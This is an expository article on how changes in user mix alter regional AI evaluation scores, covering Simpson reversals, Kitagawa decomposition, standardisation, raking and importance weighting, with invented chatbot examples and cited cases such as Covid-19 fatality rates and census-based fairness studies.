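# How changes in who uses an AI system alter its regional evaluation results, and when regions can be pooled

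## How the mix of users enters a regional result

To evaluate an AI system, an evaluator gathers a set of requests, runs the system on them, marks each reply as a success or a failure, and reports the share that succeeded. Safety evaluations work the same way but count other things, such as replies that could help someone do harm or harmless requests that the system refused. A company that offers the same chatbot in forty countries, or a regulator in any of them, may want a separate figure for each country.

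A regional result depends on both the system and the people who use it in that region. Suppose schools in one country adopt a chatbot in September. The chatbot's traffic there now includes far more homework, from younger users, perhaps in a language it handles less well, and the country's score changes even though the software is the same. Anyone who compares August with September, or this country with its neighbour, has to work out how much of the difference is due to the system.

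Statisticians studying mortality faced this problem long ago. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) begins its history of the problem in London in the winter of 1843–44, when Chadwick proposed comparing districts by their residents' average age at death. Within a month, the actuary Neison replied that this average was not a fair measure of a district's health, because districts differ in the ages of their residents. Much of the arithmetic an evaluator needs comes from the study of death rates that followed.

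A *region* is a geographic unit for which someone reports a result, such as a country, a state or a group of countries. A *stratum* is a group of users or requests that share a recorded trait, such as language, age or task, and for which the evaluator computes a separate result. The *user mix* is each stratum's share of the traffic or sample behind a result. The *target population* is the set of users or requests that the result is meant to describe, which may differ a good deal from the sample. A *pooled estimate* is one figure that an evaluator computes from the results of several regions.

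### The share-times-score identity

Take one region $r$ and sort its requests into strata, numbered by $i$. Write $w_{ri}$ for the share of the region's requests that fall in stratum $i$ (the shares add up to 1) and $s_{ri}$ for the system's score in that stratum. The region's score is then

$$S_r = \sum_i w_{ri}\, s_{ri}.$$

This identity holds for any data because it is simply the number of successes, summed over the strata, divided by the total number of requests. Keiding and Clayton write a population's crude death rate in the same form, with age groups as strata and death rates as scores.

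A pooled score brings in a second set of weights. If region $r$ supplies a share $t_r$ of all traffic, then

$$P = \sum_r t_r S_r = \sum_r \sum_i t_r\, w_{ri}\, s_{ri}.$$

An evaluator can choose other values for $t_r$, such as equal weights (see the later discussion of pooling). If the weights are traffic shares, the pooled score can change for three reasons: the system does better or worse on some kind of request, the mix inside a region shifts, or one region grows faster than another.

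In an invented example, a system serves two regions, North and South, and its requests fall into two strata, English and other languages. It succeeds on 90% of English requests and 70% of the others in each region. An update raises these rates to 92% and 74%. Over the same months, many people in South start to use the system in their own languages, and South's traffic grows.

| | Before the update | After the update |
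|---|---|---|
| Success on English requests, both regions | 90% | 92% |
| Success on other requests, both regions | 70% | 74% |
| North's mix (English/other) | 90/10 | 90/10 |
| South's mix (English/other) | 80/20 | 40/60 |
| South's share of all traffic | 20% | 50% |
| North's score | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| South's score | 86.0% | 81.2% |
| Pooled score | 87.6% | 85.7% |

South's score is 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 70 = 86 before the update and 0.40 × 92 + 0.60 × 74 = 81.2 after it. The score drops by 4.8 points even though the system has improved on every kind of request that South's users make. The pooled score also drops, by 1.9 points.

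### Simpson reversals

A *Simpson reversal* occurs when an overall comparison points the opposite way from the comparison inside every stratum. It is named after a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson. South's fall and the pooled fall are both Simpson reversals.

*Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) derives two necessary conditions for a reversal. The mix has to change along with whatever the analyst is comparing (here, the two dates), and the outcome has to differ between strata. If South's mix had stayed at 80/20, its score would have risen to 88.4%. If the system had handled all languages equally well, no change in the mix would have affected the score. Even when both conditions hold, a reversal happens only if the mix shifts far enough. After the update, South's score is 74 plus 18 times its English share, so it falls below its old value of 86% only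 if that share drops below two thirds.

The pooled score fell because South's share of traffic grew and its mix of users changed at the same time. If South had kept its old 20% of traffic, the pooled score would have risen to 88.4% despite South's new mix. Growth alone would have done little to lower the pooled score, since South would have scored nearly as high as North with an unchanged 80/20 mix.

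Regions can themselves be the strata whose mix changes. Suppose South's mix had been 40/60 all along. Its score would then have risen from 78% to 81.2% and North's from 88% to 90.2%, but the pooled score would still have fallen from 86.0% to 85.7%, because South, the weaker region, now supplies half the traffic. A reader who saw only the pooled score would conclude that the update had made the system worse in at least one region, when both had improved.

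Alipourfard and colleagues cite a study that found the same pattern over time on Reddit. The average comment got shorter over the years, even though comments got longer among users who had joined in the same year. The average fell because early joiners, who wrote the longest comments, made up a shrinking share of users.

The best-documented modern regional case comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, compared Chinese data from 17 February 2020 with Italian data from 9 March. In Italy, 4.4% of people with confirmed cases had died, compared with 2.3% in China. But no age group had a higher fatality rate in Italy, and the Italian rate was clearly lower in the age groups with most of the deaths.

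| Age group | Fatality rate, Italy | Fatality rate, China | Share of cases, Italy | Share of cases, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 17.4% | 22.4% |
| 60–69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 17.7% | 19.2% |
| 70–79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 21.4% | 8.8% |
| 80 and over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 18.4% | 3.2% |
| All ages | 4.4% | 2.3% | 100% | 100% |

About 40% of the Italian cases were people aged 70 or older, compared with about 12% of the Chinese cases. Age plays the same role here as language in the invented example, but its effect is larger because fatality rates differ far more between age groups than the 90% and 70% in that example.

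### Kitagawa's decomposition

Once an evaluator knows that both the mix and the stratum scores have moved, the natural next step is to say how much each contributed. Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard answer in 1955, for differences between death rates. With primes for the later date, and dropping the region's label, her formula in the form that Keiding and Clayton give is

$$S' - S = \underbrace{\sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\,\frac{s_i + s'_i}{2}}_{\text{mix effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i (s'_i - s_i)\,\frac{w_i + w'_i}{2}}_{\text{within-stratum effect}}.$$

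The mix effect multiplies each stratum's change in share by its average score over the two dates. For South, English loses 40 points of share at an average score of 91, and the other languages gain 40 points of share at an average score of 72:

$$-0.40 \times 91 + 0.40 \times 72 = -36.4 + 28.8 = -7.6.$$

The within-stratum effect multiplies each stratum's change in score by its average share. English gained 2 points at an average share of 0.60 and the other languages gained 4 points at an average share of 0.40:

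$$2 \times 0.60 + 4 \times 0.40 = 1.2 + 1.6 = +2.8.$$

Together they account for the 4.8-point fall. For the pooled score, where the English share of all traffic drops from 88% to 65%, the same calculation gives a mix effect of about −4.4 points and a within-stratum effect of about +2.5 points.

The averages in the formula settle how much of the change to attribute to the mix of users and how much to the update, which the data alone don't determine. If South's mix changed first, that change would lower the result by 8.0 points, at the old scores, and the update would then raise it by 3.2. If the update came first, it would raise the result by 2.4 points and the change of mix would then lower it by 7.2. The total is −4.8 points in either order, and Kitagawa's figures are the midpoints of the two estimates for each effect.

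Some analysts prefer to report the ambiguous part, the interaction, as a separate term. For South, this gives −8.0 for the change of mix at the old scores, +2.4 for the change of scores at the old mix, and +0.8 for the interaction, which arises because the stratum that grew also improved more. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies the method to the exposure of jobs to generative AI, uses the three-part version for its main results and Kitagawa's two-part version as a check, and finds a consistent pattern with both. The choice hardly matters when the interaction is as small as South's, but when the interaction is about as large as the other two terms, a report that gives only the two-part split hides its size.

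Von Kügelgen and colleagues made the equivalent calculation for Italy and China. China's overall fatality rate would have been about 3.3 points higher if its cases had the same age distribution as Italy's but kept China's fatality rate in each age group. It would have been about 0.8 points lower if China had kept its own age distribution but had Italy's rate in each age group. Together these effects add up to a difference of about 2.5 points. The actual difference was 2.2 points, and the interaction between age distribution and fatality rates accounts for the remaining gap of about 0.3 points.

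When more than two things change at once, there are more orders to average over. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) does this for machine-learning models using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each player with its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the separate distributions that may have shifted between two environments. When only the mix and the set of stratum scores can change, the rule gives exactly Kitagawa's figures. The analyst must already know which variables cause which to use the method. Zhang and colleagues construct a small case in which a model's performance changes by the same amount whether the inputs or the outcomes drifted, so the size of the change doesn't show which of them did.

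Traits such as age in years or request length have no ready-made strata, so analysts use a regression version of the method, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) explains that the original form of this decomposition assumes that the outcome depends linearly on the traits. More flexible versions exist, but as the paper's title indicates, they can misattribute differences in outcomes between populations.

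A harder problem arises when a stratum is present in one region and missing in the other. If nobody in North writes in Tamil, North has no Tamil score, and Kitagawa's formula has nothing to average. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by going through a shared population, one that gives most weight to the kinds of people who are common in both places. Their running example is a model that predicts whether a person has a job. It is right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% of the time in Maryland. They split the drop into three steps:

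- from West Virginia's mix to the shared mix, at West Virginia's error rates
- from West Virginia's error rates to Maryland's, on the shared mix
- from the shared mix to Maryland's own mix, at Maryland's error rates

The last step covers the kinds of people who are common in Maryland but rare or absent in West Virginia. If this step accounts for a large difference, the remedy may be to collect data on those people. Reweighting the West Virginia sample, which the next section discusses, cannot replace that data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two mix steps is somewhat arbitrary. The middle step matters more for a regional comparison because it uses only the kinds of people who appear in both regions' data.

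### What the gap between North and South means

Kitagawa's formula can compare two places as well as two dates. After the update, North scores 90.2% and South 81.2%. Each stratum's score is the same in both regions, so the within-stratum effect is zero and the whole 9-point gap comes from mix. English's share of traffic is 50 percentage points higher in North than in South, and the system scores 18 points higher in English, so the mix effect is 0.5 × 18 = 9 points.

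The gap is real, at least for the people in South. Out of every 1,000 requests there, 188 fail, against 98 in North. Of South's 188 failures, 156 are on requests in other languages. A ministry in South that wants to know how often the system fails its citizens needs the actual success rate of 81.2%. A standardised figure, recomputed with a fixed mix, would mislead it. A developer who wants to know whether something specific to South is broken, such as a slow local server or a badly translated interface, needs to compare the regions within each stratum, and will find no such problem there.

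A developer may still be responsible for a gap that comes from mix. The 18-point gap between English and other languages may exist because the developer trained the system almost entirely on English. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, raise this problem for evaluations that control for differences in mix. They argue that even the best possible predictor should be expected to perform unequally between groups that differ in their recorded traits, and that controlling for those traits is often informative. But after controlling for them, a poor model can show as little remaining gap as a good one, so the comparison cannot separate the difficulty of a group's cases from a model's poor fit to a group that was scarce in the training data.

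Whether the total or the strata should guide a decision depends on what caused what, and Simpson's own paper was largely about this. As Keiding and Clayton retell it, he gave two interpretations of a single table in which two variables show no association overall but a positive one within each half of the data. In the first, the variables are a medical treatment and its outcome, and the data are split by sex. The halves give the sensible answer because sex came before the treatment and the outcome. The treatment works, but an uneven spread of the sexes masks its effect in the total. In the second, the table describes a pack of cards that a baby has dirtied while playing, preferring to handle the red cards and the court cards. The variables are colour and whether a card is a court card or plain, and the data are split into clean and dirty cards. Here the total gives the sensible answer because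 the dirt was a consequence of colour and rank, so splitting the pack by dirtiness produces a meaningless association between them.

The Covid-19 comparison shows that such disagreements persist with real data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the country influences the ages of those who fall ill, and that age influences who dies. On that assumption, the difference in the totals is a real effect of the country, part of which runs through age. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) examines Italian and Chinese patients aged 60 and over, among whom the same reversal appears, but assumes that the figures result from an unobserved common cause with two possible values. It concludes that China did worse, which agrees with the results within age groups but not with the totals.

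Interpreting South's falling score requires knowing why its mix of users changed. If a telephone company there began to bundle the chatbot with its contracts, the new users have nothing to do with the update, and the stratum scores are the right evidence on whether the update helped. But people who had given up on the system in their own language may have heard that it had improved and come back. In that case, the update's success brought in the requests that lowered the regional score, and nobody is worse off. The evaluation results alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but records of when and why users arrived might.

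### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers call the two kinds of change that Kitagawa's formula separates *covariate shift* and *concept shift*. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of requests or users, while the result for each kind stays the same. Concept shift is a change in the result for the same recorded kind. Pfohl and colleagues define both for groups in a population, and call the second outcome shift. Updating the system also changes the results within strata, so an evaluator who wants to find a concept shift among the users has to keep the system version fixed.

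Covariate shift occurs, for example, when South's users send more requests in other languages but the system's success rate in each language stays the same. Concept shift occurs when the share of other-language requests stays the same, but the people who send them now ask about tenancy law instead of asking for short translations, which lowers the success rate in that stratum.

A concept shift can come from a change of mix that the evaluator did not record. Suppose the system succeeds on 80% of translations and 60% of legal questions, and the other-language stratum goes from half translations and half legal questions to one fifth translations and four fifths legal questions. The stratum's score falls from 70% to 64%. An evaluator who recorded only the language would see a concept shift, but recording the task as well would show that only the mix had changed and the result for each kind of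 request was the same. The word "recorded" in the definition therefore matters, because the type of shift depends partly on what the evaluator recorded. Cai and colleagues list changes in the distribution of unrecorded factors among the causes of this kind of shift, along with changes in user behaviour and in measurement error.

Accounting for one more trait can reverse a conclusion. Keiding and Clayton reproduce a table from the Danish statistician Westergaard, who in 1882 asked whether medicine was an unhealthy profession. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the Danish doctors in his data died. If they had died at the same rates as all Danish men of their ages, there would have been 301 deaths, so medicine looks unhealthy. But using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside gives 392 expected deaths, which makes medicine look rather healthy. The result changed because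 doctors lived disproportionately in towns, where death rates were higher. Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changes the answer. This is still about the best available test of whether the strata are fine enough, although repeated division quickly leaves too few cases in each stratum.

Real data tend to contain both kinds of shift. In Italy, the fatality rate among confirmed cases aged 70 to 79 rose from 6.4% on 9 March 2020 to 15.3% ten days later and 25.8% by 26 May. Von Kügelgen and colleagues observe that Italy's fatality rates within age groups went from lower than China's to higher in mid-March, about when parts of the Italian health service reportedly collapsed. They also warn that the count of confirmed cases depends on whom a country tests. Patients in their seventies who tested positive in May may therefore have been sicker, on average, than those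 who did in early March, and some of the rise would then reflect an unrecorded change in the mix of patients.

Pfohl and colleagues found a similar unevenness when they compared racial and ethnic groups in American census data. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, differences in the recorded traits explained a fair amount of the performance gap between groups. For a model that predicts enrolment in public health insurance, they generally did not. Both tasks used data from the same survey, so an evaluator who finds that mix explains a regional gap on one task cannot assume that it does so on another.

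Under pure covariate shift, last year's stratum scores remain valid, so an evaluator needs only the new shares to update the region's figure. Concept shift makes the stratum scores out of date, and someone has to run new tests in the region.

### Harmful replies and wrongful refusals

The identity also applies when a lower score is better. Let $s_{ri}$ be the rate of harmful replies, and suppose that 1% of replies in English and 4% of replies in other languages are harmful. With its old 80/20 mix of English and other languages, South has a harmful-reply rate of 1.6%. An update cuts the two rates to 0.8% and 3%, but South's mix moves to 40/60, so its overall rate rises to 2.1%. The system has become safer in each language, yet a South user's average request is now more likely to draw a harmful reply. A regulator would be wrong to blame the update for the rise, but would overlook real harm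 by ignoring the rise because the update was an improvement.

An overall result can also stay unchanged while results for some groups or contexts get worse. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines how training a language model to be less biased on one attribute affects its other biases. The results showed no spillover onto other attributes when analysed without regard to context, but splitting them by context revealed significant deterioration for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability where the context was ambiguous. This is weaker than a Simpson reversal as defined above, because the overall figure hid a harm but did not show an improvement. It may be the more common worry for safety work, because an unchanged overall figure gives nobody a reason to look further.

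The wrongful refusal rate is usually the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, so each stratum's weight has to be its share of the region's harmless requests. Suppose a region sends 500 medical questions and 500 coding questions, and 100 of the medical ones deserve refusal. The weights are then 400/900 and 500/900, about 44% and 56%, although the traffic is split evenly. If the proportion of requests that deserve refusal differs between strata or changes over time, weighting by shares of all traffic will give the wrong rate.

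The identity does not hold for some measures. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts common measures by whether the figure for a whole data set is a simple average over its cases. Accuracy is such an average, as is any rate of successes or harms per request, but precision is not. For a filter that flags harmful replies, precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, so its denominator is the number of flags. Precision can still be written as a weighted average over strata, with each stratum's share of the flags as its weight, but those shares depend on the filter, so changing the filter alters the weights as well as the scores. F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful replies caught, has the same problem. BLEU, a long-standing measure of translation quality, multiplies several such ratios together, and an evaluator cannot recover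 the overall figure from the strata's scores with any set of user shares. For measures like these, the evaluator has to recompute the result from the individual cases under each mix.

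## Reweighting a result to another population

South's later score of 81.2% describes the people who use the system there now. A developer may also want to know what South would have scored if its mix of users had stayed the same, or to forecast next year's score from this year's tests. Both calculations keep the score for each stratum and replace each stratum's share of the population. How an evaluator gets the new shares depends on what records exist about the population of interest.

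### Standardisation and post-stratification

*Standardisation* means recomputing results with a fixed, stated user mix, so that a reader can compare places or dates. South's later scores are 92% in English and 74% in other languages, and its earlier mix was 80/20. Standardised to that earlier mix, its later result is

$$0.80\times 92 + 0.20\times 74 = 88.4.$$

This is 2.4 points above its score before the update. With the later 40/60 mix as the standard, the gain is 3.2 points. Both mixes show a gain because the system improved in both strata. If the update had raised the English score by 3 points and lowered the other by 4, the 80/20 mix would have shown a gain of 1.6 points and the 40/60 mix a loss of 1.2. An evaluator who publishes a standardised score should therefore also publish the mix and the score for each stratum.

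This calculation needs a reliable score for every stratum in every region, which small regions rarely have. Westergaard's study of Danish doctors avoided this problem by using the death rates of a large population to calculate an expected number of deaths among the doctors, a method called *indirect standardisation*. An evaluator with 150 requests from a small region could apply North's stratum scores to that region's mix and see whether the region does better or worse than expected. Two small regions evaluated this way are still not comparable with each other, because their expected scores are based on different mixes.

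*Post-stratification* uses the same arithmetic as the first calculation, but takes the shares from a real target population. Suppose a test set for South, collected before the update, holds 800 English requests and 200 in other languages, while current traffic logs show 40% English and 60% other languages. The evaluator computes a score for each group and weights the two scores by 0.40 and 0.60. Weighting each English reply by 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 and each reply in another language by 0.60/0.20 = 3 gives the same result.

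The shares used as weights must be in the same unit as the claim, so a claim about requests needs shares of requests rather than shares of users. Suppose 60% of South's users write in languages other than English, and each sends twice as many requests as an English user. Those languages then make up 75% of requests. If the system succeeds on 90% of English requests and 70% of the others, it succeeds on 75% of all requests. An evaluator who weighted by shares of users would report 78%.

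### Raking

Post-stratifying by language and age together requires knowing the population share of every combination, such as English users under 25. The evaluator often has only separate totals for language and age. For example, a telephone company may know its customers' ages and the traffic logs may record languages, but nobody has linked the two. *Raking* reweights the sample to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeats until both match.

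Suppose that of every 1,000 requests in South, 400 are in English and 600 are in other languages, while 500 come from users under 25 and 500 from older users.

| | Sample | Fitted to language | Then fitted to age | After further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, under 25 | 200 | 100 | 125 | 136 |
| English, 25 and over | 600 | 300 | 250 | 264 |
| Other, under 25 | 100 | 300 | 375 | 364 |
| Other, 25 and over | 100 | 300 | 250 | 236 |

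The first step halves the weights of the English rows and triples those of the others. The weighted totals are then 400 requests from younger users and 600 from older ones, so the second step multiplies the younger users' weights by 500/400 and the older users' by 500/600. This changes the English total from 400 to 375, so the evaluator adjusts for language again, with a smaller correction. After a few rounds, both the language and age totals match their targets.

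Raking matches the population's totals for language and for age, but it keeps the sample's association between the two. In the sample, the odds that a request comes from someone under 25 are three times as high in other languages as in English, and they are still three times as high in the last column. This can make the estimate wrong if the association is different in the population. Suppose the system succeeds on 90% of English requests at any age, 80% of other-language requests from younger users and 60% of those from older users. The raked estimate is then 79.3%. But if 250 of every 1,000 requests in South actually come from younger users of other languages and 350 from older ones, the true score is 77.0%, even though both sets of totals still match exactly.

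### Importance weighting

Some traits are too fine to tabulate, such as the topic, length and wording of a request. *Importance weighting* handles them by weighting each test case by how much more common its features are in the target population than in the sample. Write $p(x)$ for how often features $x$ occur in the sample and $q(x)$ for how often they occur in the target population. With $y_i = 1$ for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimate is

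$$\hat S_q = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Cases with features $x$ appear in the sample at rate $p(x)$, and weighting each one by $q(x)/p(x)$ makes them count at rate $q(x)$. Post-stratification is the special case in which $x$ is the stratum label. If language is the only feature, for example, the weights are again 0.5 and 3.

Nobody can count how often each possible sentence occurs, but a classifier can estimate the ratio without estimating $p$ or $q$ separately. The evaluator pools the $n_p$ test requests with $n_q$ requests from the target population and trains a classifier to tell which pool each request came from. If $g(x)$ is its estimated probability that a request came from the target, Bayes' rule gives

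$$w(x) = \frac{n_p}{n_q}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}.$$

Pooling the 1,000 test requests from South with 3,000 from its current logs gives 2,000 requests in languages other than English. Of these, 1,800 come from the logs, so a good classifier gives such a request a 0.9 probability of coming from the logs. The odds are 9 to 1, and multiplying them by 1,000/3,000 recovers the weight of 3. For an English request, the probability is 1,200/2,000 = 0.6, the odds are 1.5, and the weight is 0.5. The main advantage of this method is that the requests from the logs need no marking.

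The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate at the extremes, because moving from 0.97 to 0.99 triples the odds and therefore the weight. Pfohl and colleagues point out that some comparisons avoid very large weights. To give a whole population the mix of one group inside it, the evaluator can weight each case by the probability that it belongs to the group, which never exceeds 1. Reweighting the group to match the whole population means dividing by that probability, and reweighting one group to match another means taking a ratio of two such probabilities, so either can produce very large weights. Estimating how a worldwide test set would score with South's mix is therefore easier than estimating a worldwide score from South's tests alone.

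### The cost in precision

A reweighted result is less precise than its sample suggests, because a few heavily weighted replies can dominate it. The *effective sample size* is the size of the unweighted sample that would give about the same precision. The usual approximation comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 800 replies have a weight of 0.5 and 200 have a weight of 3, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000. Reweighting therefore reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 1,000²/2,000 = 500.

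With scores of 90% and 70%, and the number of replies in each stratum fixed, the exact standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2\times\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{800} + 0.6^2\times\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.020,$$

or 2.0 percentage points. An unweighted sample of 500 with the new mix would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so Kish's formula is slightly optimistic here. It treats all replies as equally variable, whereas the replies with the large weights vary more than average.

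About 95% of the variance comes from the 200 replies in other languages. Testing another 400 requests in those languages would cut the standard error from about 2.0 points to 1.2, while another 400 in English would leave it at about 2.0.

The loss grows quickly as the sample's mix moves away from the target's. If the sample had 990 English replies and only 10 others, each of the 10 would have a weight of 60 and the effective sample size would be 28. Evaluators often cap the weights to prevent this, but capping biases the estimate towards the sample's own mix. A cap of 5 would leave the 10 replies with about 11% of the total weight instead of 60%, and the estimate would be close to 88% when the right answer is 78%. It is better to run more tests in the underrepresented group. Where that is impossible, partial pooling, which a later section explains, is an option.

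Weights supplied by a classifier also contain error. Pfohl and colleagues held each case's weight fixed when they resampled the test data 10,000 times to compute confidence intervals, so those intervals do not account for this error.

### The two conditions

Reweighting works only if the sample includes every stratum of the target population and the scores within each stratum also apply to that population.

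Statisticians call the first condition *positivity* or *overlap*. Suppose 15% of South's requests are now in Tamil, 40% are in English, and 45% are in other languages that the test set covers. The test set has no Tamil replies, and reweighting cannot fill that gap. Software that rescales the weights to add up to 1 will still return a score, but it will describe only the other 85% of requests. If the system scores 90% in English and 70% in the other covered languages, those requests contribute 67.5 points, so the true score could be anywhere between 67.5% and 82.5%. An evaluator can at least report that range. Such gaps are harder to notice with fine-grained features, because evaluators rarely check for empty strata.

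The second condition is the assumption of pure covariate shift from the previous section, and its failures can't be detected from the weights. Suppose the developer has not yet shipped the update and forecasts the effect of South's new mix from its earlier scores. The forecast is 0.40 × 90 + 0.60 × 70 = 78%. But the newcomers who write in other languages ask harder questions, and the score in that stratum falls to 60%. South's actual score is 0.40 × 90 + 0.60 × 60 = 72%. The forecast's 95% confidence interval, using the standard error above, runs from about 74% to 82%. It excludes the actual score because it accounts only for sampling error.

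The evaluator can detect such a change only by marking a fair number of new replies from the new population. With 200 new replies in other languages to compare with the 200 old ones, a true fall from 70% to 60% would be about twice the standard error of the difference, so the evaluator would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level.

### Data faults that resemble new users

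Faulty records can break the second condition too. Suppose the software that tags each request with a language starts to mislabel half of South's English requests. The recorded mix moves from 80/20 to 40/60, as it would if newcomers had arrived. Reweighting gives a forecast of 78%, but the users and their requests haven't changed, and the system still succeeds on 86% of the requests.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured this problem in a model that predicts churn (which customers of a music-streaming service will stop paying). A company learns only weeks later who has left, so it wants to estimate the model's current performance from older data with known outcomes. The researchers simulated a real change in behaviour by including more low-activity users. They also simulated a data fault by setting the activity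 figures of a random half of users to zero, as happens when a system fails to match users with their listening records. They then compared estimates of the model's F1 with its true value and averaged the error over 30 draws.

| What changed | Error if the evaluator assumes no change | Error with importance weighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
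| Activity records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting nearly eliminated the error when behaviour changed, but after the data fault it did worse than making no correction. In the older data, a user with zero activity had usually lost interest and was likely to leave. In the faulty data, many users with a recorded zero were still listening every day. Importance weighting gave extra weight to the old zero-activity users and so treated active customers as likely to leave. Optimal transport, which pairs new records with old ones on the assumption that the features have changed and the outcomes have not, did better after the data fault than when behaviour changed. The 0.01 is probably close to a best case, because adding low-activity users changes the mix without changing how likely a user with a given level of activity is to leave.

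Leest and colleagues propose reproducing known faults on the older data, for example by blanking the same share of age fields, and then weighting only by features that the faults did not affect. In wider tests, with missing data and real differences between periods, this reduced the average error in the churn models' estimated F1 to 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting on all features and 0.112 for no correction. When the activity records were out of date instead of missing, whether ordinary importance weighting helped depended on the measure. It raised the F1 error from 0.114 to 0.170 but cut the error in estimated accuracy from 0.126 to 0.050. For the F1 of models that predict loan defaults, no correction was slightly better than the combined method when data were missing.

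The faults in these tests were artificial, and in the main comparisons Leest and colleagues assumed that the company had identified them correctly. In an example that follows one churn model over twelve weeks, the combined method missed a sharp drop in performance in the eighth week, when the churn rate nearly doubled. The drop also occurred without the added faults, and its cause is unknown.

### Gaps that weighting can explain

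If an evaluator reweights two groups or regions to the same mix and the gap between their results disappears, the difference in mix explains the gap. Pfohl and colleagues worked out when to expect the gap to disappear. They study models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as a filter that predicts whether a request is harmful, and distinguish set-ups by causal order. The recorded traits may come before the outcome, as schooling comes before income, or after it, as symptoms come after a disease. Their results for models that are not told which group a case belongs to are as follows.

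| Set-up | What differs between groups | Weighting that explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of traits | By traits |
| Outcome shift | The outcome for people with the same traits | Neither traits nor outcome |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | By outcome |
| Presentation shift | The traits of people with the same outcome | Neither traits nor outcome |
| Complex shift | Both the mix and the relationship | Neither traits nor outcome |

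To test whether a trait explains a gap between groups, evaluators reweight the whole population to match one group on that trait and compare the result with the group's actual performance. Any remaining difference means the trait does not fully explain the gap. If one region's users send a filter more harmful requests, but harmful requests look alike everywhere, the evaluator should weight by harmfulness. Weighting by topic would not generally remove the gap.

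The results change when group membership is one of the model's inputs. Weighting by traits then explains the gap under covariate shift only if the model is the best possible predictor for each group, because a flawed model can treat people with identical traits differently depending on their group. In all other set-ups, including label shift, weighting by an ideal model's own risk score explains the gap. Chatbots that are given or can infer a user's country are closer to this case, but they are not ideal predictors.

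Reweighting can also make a gap disappear even if the mix of users didn't cause it. If the traits used for weighting nearly identify a group, the weighted population consists almost entirely of that group's own members, so the evaluator compares the group with itself. Pfohl and colleagues show that controlling for traits then seems to explain any gap, whatever its cause. This can easily happen in regional evaluations, since a trait such as writing in Tamil may occur in only one of the regions. Before attributing the gap to the mix of users, an evaluator should check how many of the heavily weighted cases come from other regions.

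Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated data, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing in each set-up, and the results generally matched. For models that did not know the group, weighting by traits removed the gap in average log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) only under covariate shift or when the traits nearly identified the group. The same pattern appeared for six other measures, including precision.

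The causal structure of real data is unknown, but the researchers could still check the second condition by comparing models with and without access to a person's race and ethnicity. They used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018. Access to race and ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance for nearly every group, but improved predictions of income only slightly. The other recorded traits therefore missed something relevant to insurance that differed between groups, which agrees with the weighted comparisons described earlier. An evaluator of a chatbot could run the same check by testing whether region helps predict success once language, task and age are known. The census estimates may not represent California's actual population, because the researchers followed common practice and did not apply the survey's own weights.

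*Selection bias* adds a further problem, because the cases that reach the evaluator may differ from the cases that occur. The effect depends on what determines whether a case is included. Pfohl and colleagues find that if selection depends only on traits and group membership, the best model that uses group membership still gives accurate probabilities for the full population, although its average performance may change. If selection depends only on the outcome, the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If it depends on the outcome together with traits or group, the errors can also differ between groups, and no general guarantee holds. In a simulation that kept 50% of positive cases from one group, 25% from the other, and 80% of negative cases from both, the distortions matched the theory.

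In chatbot evaluations, such bias often comes from test sets built from replies that users chose to rate. Suppose failures are twice as likely as successes to be rated. South's true scores of 90% and 70% would then appear as about 82% and 54%. Reweighting these to the correct 40/60 mix gives 65%, but the true score is 78%. Knowing the languages perfectly would not fix this, because a reply's chance of being rated depends on whether it succeeded.

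### Splitting a fall in performance

When performance drops and both kinds of shift are possible, a method from Cai and colleagues estimates how much each contributed. Their three steps through a shared population, described in the previous section, need a definition of "shared". They choose the mix

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is large only where both populations have many cases. A classifier again supplies the weights. If the two pools are the same size, each case gets a weight equal to the probability that it came from the *other* population, so a case that only one place could have produced counts for almost nothing. With these weights the evaluator can compute each population's score on the shared mix, and subtraction then gives the three parts of the drop.

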